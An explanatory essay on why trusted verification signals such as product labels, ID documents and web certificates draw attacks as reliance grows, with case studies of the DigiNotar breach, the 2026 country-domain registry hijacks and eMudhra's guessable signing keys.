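# How a Trusted Verification Layer Becomes the Target Once Everyone Relies on It

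## How a trusted check works and why reliance attracts attack

The US government lets manufacturers put the Energy Star label on refrigerators, computers and other products that use less energy than comparable models. The Environmental Protection Agency introduced the label in 1992, and by 2009 more than 40,000 product models carried it. Shoppers who see it don't measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, and could hardly do so in the shop. Federal agencies had to buy products with this label or an equivalent federal designation, and states planned rebates around it.

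In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, tested how hard it was to get the Energy Star label. They set up four sham manufacturers and applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), 15 were certified, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A computer monitor was approved in less than half an hour. Real companies found two of the sham firms on the list of Energy Star partners and contacted them, wanting to buy their products. For most products, the programme accepted the manufacturer's figures without checking them.

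The label is a *verification signal*, which people rely on instead of checking for themselves. Other signals include certificates, numbers, badges, scores, seals and signatures. The Energy Star programme is the *issuer*, the body that grants the signal and vouches for it. The refrigerator is the *subject*, though a subject can also be a person, a website or a piece of software. The shopper and the purchasing agency are *relying parties*, who act on the signal without repeating the check. An issuer can also withdraw a signal, which is called *revocation*, but this works only if relying parties check whether the signal has been withdrawn.

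### Why people delegate the check

One check can serve everybody. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a laboratory test of a refrigerator costs $500 and that 10,000 buyers want to know the result. Separate tests would cost them $5 million in total. If the result of one test is put on a label, the test costs $500 and each buyer only has to read the label. In practice hardly any buyer would pay for a test, so without the label most of them would not know the result.

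People cannot check some qualities directly, such as a stranger's honesty, however hard they try. *Streetwise* (Gambetta and Hamill, 2005) studies how taxi drivers in Belfast and New York decide which strangers to let into the car. A New York driver could meet 20 to 25 new passengers in a working day, or well over 7,000 in a year, and had to judge each one quickly on very little information. Drivers therefore rely on signs that they believe go along with honesty, such as waiting at a well-lit corner rather than in a dark alley, but robbers learn this and wait at well-lit corners too.

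One way to solve the driver's problem is to have an issuer examine the subject once, more carefully than any relying party could, and put the result in a form that a stranger can read at a glance. But the relying parties then stop examining the subject themselves, so anyone who obtains the signal no longer has to fool each of them separately.

### Four routes of attack, and over-reading

An attacker can turn a verification signal against the people who rely on it in four ways.

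- *Imitation* means copying the look of a signal, or posing as the issuer, without obtaining a real signal. In 2006 street sellers near MacArthur Park in Los Angeles offered authentic-looking identity documents for as little as $150, according to a news story that the security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted (Schneier's *Comments from a Fake ID Salesman*).
- *False issuance* means getting a real signal from an honest issuer by deceiving it or the sources it consults. GAO's alarm clock is an example.
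- *Compromise* means taking over the issuer's keys, systems or staff accounts, as an intruder did in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites.
- *Capture* means bending the issuer's judgement through payment, dependence or pressure, without breaking in. A corrupt employee of Virginia's motor vehicle department sold real licences in false names for $1,000 each, and some of the September 11 hijackers had them, by the account of Schneier, in *Essays in the Category "ID Cards"*.

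The two prices come from different years and places, so the comparison is loose, but it makes sense that a real licence in a false name should cost more than a copy, because the real one will pass when a police officer looks it up.

All four routes benefit from *over-reading*, which is when relying parties take a signal to mean more than the issuer checked. The best-measured case is the padlock that browsers long showed beside a web address. It meant that the connection to the site was secure, not that the people running the site were honest. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 American Chrome users a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock, a neutral icon or no icon. Of those who saw the padlock, 74% said they would probably go on with the order, compared with 50% of those who saw no icon. When the researchers asked what the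 padlock meant, 89% got it at least partly wrong, mostly by expecting the site itself to be safe. The effect on real shopping may be smaller, because nobody spent money in the survey and fewer than half of those who saw the padlock mentioned it when they explained their judgement.

A fraudster can exploit trust in the padlock without attacking any issuer, by obtaining a genuine certificate for his own fraudulent site. The browser then displays the padlock. Bitdefender, a security company, reported that most phishing sites (fake sites that collect passwords) used secure connections by 2023, when Google decided to retire the icon from Chrome.

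A weak check can also be more dangerous than no check if people trust it too much. *ID Cards and ID Fraud* (Schneier, 2005) relays an argument that fraudsters could get the new British photocard driving licence fairly easily, but people accepted it as proof of identity far more readily than the old paper one because it looked like photo ID. The harm may then fall on someone who never touched the card. *Security Implications of Economics of ID Cards* (Shostack) warns that if everyone considers a card system secure, they will presume that the person named on the card was the one who used it, and a victim of identity theft will find that presumption hard to rebut.

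### The attacker's arithmetic

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, n the number of relying parties it then reaches, v the attacker's gain from each of them, and c the cost of the attempt. The attack pays when

p × n × v > c

The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | p | n | v | Expected gain | c | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little reliance | 10% | 1,000 | $5 | $500 | $20,000 | No |
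| Heavy reliance, same defence | 10% | 1,000,000 | $5 | $500,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Heavy reliance, better defence | 1% | 1,000,000 | $5 | $50,000 | $100,000 | No |

The issuer's defences are the same in the top two rows, and only the number of relying parties differs. The attack becomes profitable once n passes c ÷ (p × v), here 40,000 relying parties. The better defences in the bottom row raise that threshold to 2 million. Growing reliance raises the attacker's gain automatically, but the attack's cost rises and its chance of success falls only if somebody spends money on defence.

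Security writers had this idea well before the current worries about AI. In 2004, Schneier's *A National ID Card Wouldn't Make Us Safer* argued that a single national ID would be "an exceedingly valuable document", with a correspondingly greater incentive to forge it. The same year, the Shostack + Friends Blog predicted in *Virginia Misses Point, Over-reacts* that if more places checked smarter cards, fraud at the point of issue would increase. It proposed making an important card single-use, which would keep n low in the terms above.

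The attacker pays c once for the whole attack, however many victims there are. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that most internet users go unharmed each year, despite the many holes in their defences, because an attack on a mass of people has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. When people protect themselves separately, the attacker's cost grows with the number of victims. A shared verification signal removes that protection, because one forged certificate works on everybody who accepts it.

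Fixed costs also hold attackers back, at least for a time. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argued that the large initial cost of developing an attack on a software flaw makes mass attackers selective and slow. In records of two million attack signatures, they found that attackers tended, as the model predicted, to use a single flaw per software version, prefer flaws that were easy to exploit, and adopt new ones slowly. A weak issuer may therefore escape attack for years while few people rely on it, so its clean record is little evidence of how it will fare later.

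The inequality fits thieves best. For an intelligence service that wants to read one person's mail, n may be 1, and v may reflect a value that no thief would see in that mail. The service will attack a signal that few parties rely on if its target is one of them.

### Many issuers

Many systems have a large number of issuers whose signals count equally. If each of k issuers fails in a given year with probability q, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of them fails is

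1 − (1 − q)^k

If each issuer independently fails with probability q = 1%, the chance that at least one fails is 1% for a single issuer and about 63% for 100. If relying parties accept a signal from any of the 100, an attacker needs only one that failed, however careful the other 99 were.

Most of the benefit of requiring two issuers to agree comes from fixing beforehand which two. The chance that two particular independent issuers both fail is q², or 1 in 10,000 at the same failure rate. If any two of the hundred will do, the attacker can pick whichever two have failed, and the chance that at least two fail in the year is about 26%.

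It also depends on the issuers being independent, and often they are not. Two offices that issue identity documents may both accept the same easily forged birth certificate. Schneier made this point about the national card, since applicants would establish their identity with other documents, all of them easier to forge. Issuers may also run the same software. *The double-edged sword of Cloud computing in Critical Information Infrastructure Protection*, from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, notes that physical redundancy, such as a second data centre, does not protect against attacks on a software flaw. If there is a 0.5% chance that a shared flaw brings down both issuers at once, the chance of a joint failure is at least 0.5%, fifty times q².

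### When a signal is worth copying

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the source of the standard explanation for why some signals are much harder to fake than others. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see the applicant's education. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Reaching education level y costs a less productive worker y, in money and effort, and a more productive worker half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone at or above some threshold y* and 1 to everyone else.

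A less productive worker who meets the threshold is left with 2 − y*, so staying at 1 is better if y* is above 1. A more productive worker who meets it is left with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 as long as y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. At a threshold of 1.5, a more productive worker who meets it ends up with 1.25, while a less productive worker who did so would end up with 0.5.

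The sorting works only because the signal is harder for the unqualified to get. If education were equally hard for both groups, it would be worth getting for both or for neither, and the employer would learn nothing from it. When Twitter began selling its blue check for a flat monthly fee, an impostor paid no more than an honest account holder. Similarly, a robber can stand under a street lamp as easily as a customer can, so standing there doesn't help tell them apart.

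Extending Spence's example shows how reliance can weaken a signal. Suppose the reward for meeting the threshold rises from 2 to 5 while the costs of education stay the same. At the old threshold of 1.5, a pretender now ends up with 3.5, far more than the 1 he would otherwise get, so everyone meets the threshold and it no longer separates the groups. To separate them again, the threshold has to be between 4 and 8. A signal that was costly enough to be reliable when little depended on it can become unreliable when more does, even if the signal itself hasn't changed.

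Cost is one deterrent and the risk of detection is another. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, modelled a person who may pretend to belong to a group and a checker who may pay to investigate. If investigating costs more than it saves, the checker never does it, and faking rises with the stakes. If the checker investigates some claims, the relation turns round. The share of fakes among all claims then settles at

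d ÷ (l × (1 − m))

where d is the cost of an investigation, l the checker's loss from missing a fake, and m the chance that a fake survives investigation. What the faker stands to gain does not appear in the formula at all. With invented numbers, if an investigation costs $1, a missed fake costs $20 and half of all fakes survive, then 10% of claims will be false. If the loss from a missed fake rises to $100, the share falls to 2%. Only when the stakes rise so far that the checker investigates everyone, with a method that is none too accurate, does faking climb again.

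Unlike Fearon's checker, an issuer often doesn't bear the loss from a missed fake. If a household buys a heat pump with a false Energy Star rating, for example, the household pays the higher bills. The issuer therefore has less reason to investigate than the people who rely on it would like, and they have stopped investigating because the issuer is supposed to do it.

### The case that reliance makes signals safer

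Fearon's middle range also supports a rival account, in which heavy reliance improves security because higher stakes bring more checking, which reduces fraud. An issuer with a million relying parties can spend $1 million on defence at a dollar per party, and none of them could buy comparable protection for a dollar. ENISA's 2009 paper on cloud computing says that large concentrations of data are a more attractive target, but that shared defences can be more robust and cost less for the protection they provide. GAO's test provides some evidence for this. The controls worked in two cases where Energy Star required verification by a specific outside firm that the programme had chosen. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the programme tightened its certification and enforcement after the report.

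On this account, a well-defended issuer may also lead attackers to try other methods. Mass attackers prefer easy work, and a phisher who can get an ordinary certificate for his own site doesn't need to break into the issuer. People still lose money, even though nobody has breached the issuer's systems.

Known failures are also a biased sample. A break-in at a trusted issuer makes news, but a year in which millions of certificates worked does not, so collecting famous failures will make trusted signals look worse than they are. Undetected fraud makes them look better than they are. Fearon observes that one might know how many teenagers were caught buying alcohol with a fake card, but not how many own one. Heavily used signals probably also get more attention from journalists and researchers, so known failures could rise with reliance even if actual failures did not. GAO's figure of 15 out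 of 20 measures how often false applications succeeded. GAO did not test products already on sale, and the share of those with a false label could be far lower.

Separating the two accounts would require counts of attempts, successes and people relying on the signal, before and after reliance grew. Attempts could increase under either account, but losses per relying party should rise if reliance grows faster than defence and fall if the rival account is right. Covert tests like GAO's, repeated at regular intervals on issuers of different sizes, would be better evidence than lists of incidents, because the tester knows how many fakes it submitted.

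Systems with interchangeable issuers offer another test. A false certificate from the smallest issuer can deceive as many people as one from the largest, so an attacker weighing effort against payoff should target whichever issuer is easiest to beat. If the known attacks cluster on the largest issuers instead, either this reasoning is incomplete or people have mostly looked for attacks there.

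## DigiNotar, 2011: a break-in at a web certificate authority

In 2011, several dozen companies and governments could issue certificates for websites, and browsers accepted certificates from all of them equally. That summer an intruder broke into one of these issuers, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and used its systems to make certificates for Google and dozens of other names. For most of August, attackers used one of these certificates to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran.

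### Certificates and chains of trust

A web certificate is a small file that ties a domain name, such as google.com, to a public key. The site keeps the matching private key secret. When a browser connects, the site sends its certificate and proves that it holds the private key, and the two sides then encrypt everything that follows. Without the certificate, the browser could not tell whose key it was using, and a user could have an encrypted conversation with an impostor.

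Anyone can write a certificate, so browsers check the signature on it. A certificate authority issues certificates and signs them with its own key, and the browser checks these signatures in a chain. The authority usually signs a site's certificate with the key of an intermediate certificate, which it uses for daily work, and signs the intermediate with the key of its root certificate. The chain ends at the root because the browser's maker has put it on a built-in list.

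Getting onto a browser's list of trusted authorities took money and evidence of careful work, but the list was long. In *Hacking Away at the Internet's Security*, the internet engineer Geoff Huston counted about 80 entities in his own browser, including the Japanese government, the computer maker Dell and DigiNotar. Any of them could sign a certificate for any domain. If an authority that Google didn't use signed a certificate for google.com, an ordinary browser could not detect the mistake, and Google had no regular way of finding out. An attacker therefore needed only one authority with weak security.

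Browsers could also check whether an authority had revoked a certificate. Most sent the certificate's serial number to the authority, which answered "good", "revoked" or "unknown". DigiNotar's log of these queries later became the main evidence of the harm.

### The break-in

DigiNotar hired the security company Fox-IT on 30 August 2011. Most of the public record comes from Fox-IT's two reports. Prins wrote the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (2011), in less than a week. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues wrote the final report, *Black Tulip* (2012).

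The first traces date from 17 June, when the intruder took over two public web servers running old software with known flaws. The intruder then moved into the office network and, on 1 July, into the protected section with the certificate-issuing servers. The intruder began trying to make certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. The logs show more than 280 false certificates from that day, and the Google certificate that later caused the damage is also dated 10 July.

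DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when staff got a broken automated check running again. The check was meant to compare issued certificates with the company's office records every day. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find, 128 at first and about 200 more over the next eight days. On 20 July the intruder made another 124. On 28 July staff found that someone at an Iranian address had checked the status of a false certificate. By the end of the month the company believed it had contained the break-in, and it told neither the public nor Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

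Fox-IT listed 531 false certificates under 53 names, including Facebook, Skype, the anonymity network Tor, Microsoft's update service and the CIA. Of the 531, 187 bore the names of certificate authorities such as VeriSign, though Prins believed that these were ordinary certificates that could not sign others. The true total may be higher, because the investigators could pick out only certificates with conspicuous names and would have missed a false one for a small business. The intruder had also tampered with the logs, which were stored on servers the intruder controlled. DigiNotar's records did not even contain the Google certificate that the attackers used. Without a full record of what it had issued, DigiNotar could not be sure of revoking every false certificate.

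DigiNotar protected these servers very well physically, with interlocking doors, a hand scanner and a PIN, but its network security was poor. All the issuing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak administrator password opened them all. Prins found no antivirus software on the servers he investigated, and the most critical ones contained malicious programs that such software can normally detect. The signing keys were kept in separate secure hardware, and staff had to activate them with a smartcard. But several keys seem to have stayed active so that the system could sign its regular lists of revoked certificates, which meant an intruder in control of the server could use them too. DigiNotar ran many certificate authorities on these machines, and Fox-IT could clear only one, because its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault the whole time.

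### Who was harmed, and how far the evidence goes

Attackers can use a false certificate only if traffic reaches their machines. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought that the attackers most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into network addresses, which sent people trying to reach Google to the attackers' machines. Their browsers received a certificate from an authority on their trusted list, checked its status with DigiNotar and gave no warning.

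The number of these checks jumped on 4 August. By the evening of 29 August, when DigiNotar revoked the certificate, its server had confirmed it as "good" 654,313 times to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. A sample of the rest came mostly from proxies and similar relays, which people in Iran could have used to hide their location.

DigiNotar's server reported the fraudulent certificate as good, even though DigiNotar had no record of it, because the technical standard prescribed that answer for unknown serial numbers. On 1 September, Fox-IT had the server changed to reject any certificate missing from DigiNotar's records. The server's query log could have exposed the fraud weeks earlier, since it showed roughly 25,000 queries a day for a certificate that DigiNotar had no record of, but apparently nobody compared the log with the records.

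News reports treated the IP addresses in the log as individual users. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, for example, reported about 300,000 compromised Gmail accounts. The log cannot show how many accounts were compromised, because a whole office may share one address, one person may use several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 sent no queries at all. A query also shows only that a browser received the false certificate, not that its user typed in a password or that anyone read the mail. Attackers in this position could have taken passwords and login cookies, read stored mail and reset the victim's passwords on other sites. Investigators would have needed Google's data to learn how often they did so.

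The press blamed the Iranian government. That is plausible given the targets and the effort involved, but Fox-IT's published evidence points only to a perpetrator in Iran. The evidence includes an Iranian IP address that the intruder seems to have exposed by connecting once, for a few seconds, without the usual proxy.

### How the fraud came to light

At the end of August, a Gmail user in Iran wrote on a Google support forum that Google's Chrome browser had blocked Google's site because of an invalid certificate. Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) explained that, besides its general list of authorities, Chrome had a much shorter one for Gmail and Google's login page. DigiNotar was not on the shorter list. Limiting a site to such a list is called pinning. The German government's computer emergency team passed the user's report to its Dutch counterpart, which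 alerted DigiNotar on 29 August.

With pinning, a browser accepts certificates for a site only from issuers chosen in advance, so an attacker who breaks into any other issuer can't use its certificates to impersonate that site. Chrome could do this for Google's sites because Google made both. Chrome's list of pinned issuers didn't protect Skype, for which the intruder had made 22 certificates, or people using other browsers. Iranians commenting under Google's notice complained that US export rules kept them from downloading Chrome.

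The attack also had to be very large to prompt that forum post. Fox-IT found status queries for eight other unknown serial numbers, at most 231 for each, which may have come from tests or small attacks. An attacker reading the mail of twenty people, on a site that no browser pinned, might never have been caught.

Huston favoured a more general remedy, in which domain owners use a secured version of the domain name system to publish which certificate or authority browsers should accept. An attacker would then have to break into one particular authority and also falsify the domain records. He thought widespread use might take five years or more. The next section describes a different approach, public logs of certificates.

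### The cost of withdrawing trust

Mozilla permanently removed DigiNotar from its products, and its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons. First, DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, although some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Second, nobody knew how many false certificates existed. Third, people were already using them against victims.

Dropping DigiNotar was much harder for the Netherlands. The company also issued certificates under the Dutch state's own root, and the land registry, vehicle registration and the citizens' login for government services all used them. Computers also used them to exchange data with each other, with no person there to click past a warning. Mozilla first exempted these certificates at the government's request, because the Dutch emergency team believed that the break-in had not affected them. On 2 September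 Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out that they had been affected. The government withdrew its assurance and Mozilla ended the exemption.

*Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, by the Dutch inspectorate for security and justice, reconstructs the following days. That evening a committee of ministers met, and DigiNotar's American parent company, Vasco, agreed in a conference call that the state would take over DigiNotar's operations. During the night the interior minister announced the takeover and withdrew the government's trust in DigiNotar's certificates. The state took over an issuer it no longer trusted because somebody had to keep the certificates working while their users moved to other issuers. The government also feared that browser makers would otherwise reject every certificate under the state's root, including those from issuers that nobody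 had broken into.

Microsoft then planned an update for Tuesday 6 September that would make Windows reject all DigiNotar certificates. Dutch officials feared this could stop payments and asked for a delay. If they called the certificates safe and Microsoft blocked them anyway, the public would lose confidence, but if they called them unsafe, they might cause the disruption themselves. Microsoft worried about falling behind competitors that had already acted. It finally agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for a week, but refused to issue a joint press release because it did not want to seem to take direction on security from a government. During that week, Windows computers in the country continued to accept certificates that the Dutch government had publicly said it no longer trusted, unless their users chose to install the update.

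Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and seven teams of specialists went to help municipalities. IEEE Spectrum relayed a report that the government was telling citizens to go back to pen and paper. The login service was safe to use again by 6 September, but the certificates under the state's root were not revoked until 28 September, and most of DigiNotar's others were not revoked until 1 November. Even then, the tax administration kept using its own DigiNotar certificates, with extra precautions. Fox-IT never examined two of DigiNotar's systems because the tax service could not go without them long enough.

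In late August, Vasco predicted that the break-in would have minimal effect on DigiNotar's web certificate business. On 14 September the Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie judged that the government had handled the crisis effectively. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* looked more broadly at how the government protected its digital communication with citizens and called for a strong improvement.

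### Why DigiNotar?

Most of the evidence suggests that the Dutch government's reliance on DigiNotar did not draw the attack. The intruder had administrator rights on the server that issued the government's certificates, yet Fox-IT found no proof of a false one, only serial numbers that it could not explain. The known false certificates were for companies such as Google and Skype, and the known victims were in Iran, where probably few people had heard of DigiNotar. Any issuer their browsers trusted would have served the attacker just as well, and DigiNotar's old software and weak password made it an easy target.

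Comodo, a much larger certificate authority, had suffered a similar attack in March 2011. The intruder obtained nine false certificates, for Google, Microsoft, Skype, Yahoo and others, by breaking into Italian partner firms that handled registrations for Comodo. As at DigiNotar, the attacker seems to have looked for an easy way in. A script at DigiNotar contained the same Persian phrase investigators had found in the Comodo case, roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader".

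A hacker claimed both attacks, so they may be the work of one person or group, which makes them weaker evidence than two independent attacks would be. Failed attempts on better-defended authorities would probably have stayed out of the news. The hacker said he had also broken into four other authorities. GlobalSign, the one that IEEE Spectrum named, stopped issuing certificates, investigated and resumed the following week. He gave a different motive for choosing DigiNotar, saying he wanted to punish the Dutch government for the conduct of its soldiers at Srebrenica in 1995. If true, that explains why he picked a Dutch company, but not why the victims were Iranian.

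Comodo kept its place in browsers. Mozilla explained that Comodo had detected and contained the false certificates and reported them immediately, so that browser makers could block them. There is a good argument for treating the two companies differently, since an issuer that expects to be removed after an honest report has a strong reason to hide the next break-in. But removing Comodo would also have broken far more websites than removing DigiNotar did, and we can't tell from these two cases how much that affected the decision.

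## Public certificate logs and two incidents of October 2026

In 2011 Google had no way to look up which certificates existed in its name. After the DigiNotar break-in, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, which lets every domain owner do this. It consists of *transparency logs*, public records of issued certificates that anyone can search. Log operators can add to these records but cannot edit them without detection. Chrome has required logging for all new website certificates since 2018, and Safari and Firefox later did the same. Two incidents that tested the system came to light in October 2026, one at three small domain registries and one at an Indian certificate authority.

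### How a certificate log works

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version of it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the entry within a set time, typically a day. The authority puts these promises into the finished certificate.
3. The log adds the entry to its public record.
4. A browser that receives the certificate looks for promises from at least two logs it recognises. If they are missing, it refuses the certificate.
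5. Domain owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates that they did not ask for.

The record takes the form of a hash tree. A hash function h turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if the data changes at all. With four certificates A, B, C and D, the log computes

left = h(h(A), h(B))

right = h(h(C), h(D))

root = h(left, right)

The operator then signs and publishes the root. If it later deletes or alters B, *left* changes, and the root no longer matches the one the operator signed. To prove that B is in the tree, the operator supplies only h(A) and *right*, and anyone holding B can then recompute the root. In a log of a billion certificates, such a proof takes about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's.

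Logging lets people detect false issuance but does not prevent it. No log checks whether an applicant was entitled to a certificate, so a false certificate receives the logs' promises of inclusion like any other. It works in browsers until somebody notices the log entry and gets the certificate blocked.

### Certificates for hijacked country domains

In late September 2026, attackers took over the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). A registry keeps the master list of where to find each domain's records in the domain name system (DNS). According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), the attackers changed these records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and other organisations' domains.

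Whoever requested the certificates deceived the issuing authorities by passing the usual test of domain control. In this test, an authority may give the applicant a random value to publish in the domain's DNS records and then look for it there (Google, 2025). Anyone who controls the records can pass, and Google saw no reason to think that the authorities had done anything wrong. Since March 2025, authorities have had to run the test from several network locations, a rule described in Google's *Chrome Security*. This stops an attacker who misdirects traffic along one route, but not one who falsifies records at the registry, because those records look the same from every location.

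Google did not say how many certificates the attackers got, but outsiders could count them in the logs. *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a search for a small set of Google and YouTube names found 12 certificates covering seven domains. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, had issued 11 of them, and ZeroSSL had issued the other. *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* (CircleID) reports that the news site iTnews counted 32 by comparing the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates.

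The two counts are compatible because iTnews included other organisations' domains. If its 32 certificates include all 12 for Google and YouTube, about 20 were for other victims' domains. Nobody had reproduced the larger count by 8 October, when CircleID wrote about it. That count may also be too low, since the method could find only certificates Google had already identified and blocked.

The logs also show that the attackers obtained certificates under .gh on 22 September, .sl on 25 September and .as on 27 September, in most cases within about 90 minutes for each country. The false certificates were easy to identify because Google's own authority had issued every other recent certificate for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* that Google searched the logs for further victims and found several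 leading global brands.

According to times collected by The Hacker News, the authorities revoked the certificates between 34 hours and more than six and a half days after each first appeared in a log. By comparison, DigiNotar's false Google certificate stayed valid for 50 days. Speed still mattered, because the authorities revoked the two .gh certificates on 26 September and the attackers struck .as the next day. Google wrote on 6 October that it had learned of the hijacks "last week", which would be after those first revocations, so somebody else may have noticed first. The logs record that an authority issued a certificate, but not whether anyone used it to deceive a visitor, so they cannot show how much harm the attackers did.

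Domain owners can also publish a record naming the certificate authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domains. During a hijack, the attacker controls that record too. Mascellino noted that Google still recommended restoring a strict record afterwards, because authorities may reuse an earlier successful test of domain control, which could let the attacker get new certificates after losing control of the domain.

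Signed DNS records can prevent some false certificates. *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack* describes an April 2026 attack on eth.limo, a naming service for cryptocurrency sites. The attacker redirected the domain to false records but lacked the key to sign them, so systems that checked signatures rejected them. The company credited these checks with preventing a false certificate. Signature checks would probably help less against someone who controls the registry, since the registry publishes the data used to verify the signing key.

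The hijackers could get certificates only for names under the three endings, such as google.com.gh but not google.com, while the other incident was not limited to those endings.

### eMudhra's guessable keys

eMudhra is an Indian company that had been on browsers' lists for about eight years. When it applied to Mozilla in 2018, it pointed to its work for India's tax department and army, according to MK, in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm*. On 30 April 2025 it generated the keys for 24 intermediate certificates, the kind that authorities use to sign websites' certificates. Eight of the private keys were smaller than 256. One was the number 4 and another was 56, as Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reported.

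A private key of this type is supposed to be a random number more than 100 digits long. The matching public key, which appears in the certificate, is easy to compute from the private key, but working backwards is infeasible when the private key has so many possible values. If the private key is below 256, anyone can compute the public key for each possible value and see which one matches. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight private keys on his laptop in less than a second. An attacker could use six of them to sign a certificate for any website. The other two were for signing software.

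The cause seems to have been a rehearsal for a key transfer. eMudhra planned to send the keys to data centres in the United States and Europe because some customers required their data to stay there. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's explanation that staff generated sound keys, then practised encrypting, decrypting and re-importing them. This left two objects with the same label for each key. The re-imported objects contained different, weak data, and staff used them for the certificates. Hochstein points out that both the customers' requirement and the rehearsal were meant to make the system safer.

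The certificates were public, so anyone could have tested them, but publishing them didn't make anyone responsible for doing so. No outsider reported the problem for almost 18 months. Another authority, Sectigo, also signed all eight in May 2025, so software that recognised Sectigo but not eMudhra trusted them too. On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne found the flaw while checking a shared database of authorities' certificates. He used each key to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" and sent the signatures to the browser makers and eMudhra.

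### What the empty logs prove

The Chrome team told The Hacker News that no website certificate signed with the weak keys appeared in the logs before Chrome blocked the keys (*Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software*, 2026). This is strong evidence that nobody used the keys against Chrome, Safari, Edge or Firefox. These browsers would reject a forged certificate that lacked log operators' promises to publish it, and a forger could get those promises only by submitting the certificate to the logs.

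Much other software doesn't look for the promises. A script that downloads updates, a phone app or a mail server may accept any certificate with a valid chain of signatures. A forger attacking such software has no reason to log his certificates, so they would be missing from the logs whether or not he attacked. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site set up by Mozilla cryptography engineer Dennis Jackson, states that it is unknown whether attackers exploited the keys in this way. The logs don't help with the two software-signing keys either, because the logging rules apply only to website certificates.

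The same software was also the hardest to repair. In 2011 most browsers accepted a certificate if the issuing authority didn't answer their status query, so an attacker who controlled the network could keep using a revoked certificate by blocking the query. Browser makers now distribute their own lists of revoked certificates, which take effect without a browser update or restart.

| Who acted | What they did | When, in October 2026 |
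|---|---|---|
| Google | Blocked the six website keys in Chrome | 17 October, 19:45 UTC |
| Mozilla | Blocked all eight certificates in Firefox | 17 October, 22:59 UTC |
| eMudhra | Revoked the certificates | 18 October, by 09:38 UTC |
| Apple | Blocked them on its devices | 19 October |
| Microsoft | Blocked them on its platforms | 20 October |

Chrome blocked the keys themselves 100 minutes after Google received the report, so the block also covered the copies that Sectigo had signed. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) warned that a forger could impersonate any website to other software that still trusted the certificates.

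eMudhra's own revocation was enough only for software that checks for revocation reliably and rejects a certificate if it gets no answer. Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, told other software makers to block the eight certificates or, if they had no way to do that, to consider dropping the roots above them. Mozilla removed one eMudhra root from the list of authorities that many other programs copy, knowing that this would cut some of their users off from legitimate sites. Jackson's site lists more than 20 software packages that needed a fix, including Debian, Python's certificate bundle and the Go programming language. Each fix protects people only after they install it.

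### What happened to eMudhra

On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global business of website certificates. The company told the news agency IANS that the business brought in about 1% of its revenue (Prokerala, *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident*, 2026). Its shares fell 20% that day (Free Press Journal, *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw*, 2026). This small part of one company's business had been enough to put any website at risk of impersonation, and an issuer that earns so little from certificates has a weak commercial reason to spend heavily on protecting them.

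eMudhra's chairman said that it had handled the incident diligently. The browser makers disagreed. Mozilla had sent questions on 20 October and was still waiting three days later, as The Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026) recounts. On 26 October the company apologised for the flaw and promised an independent review, which it gave to the accounting firm KPMG, according to Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026).

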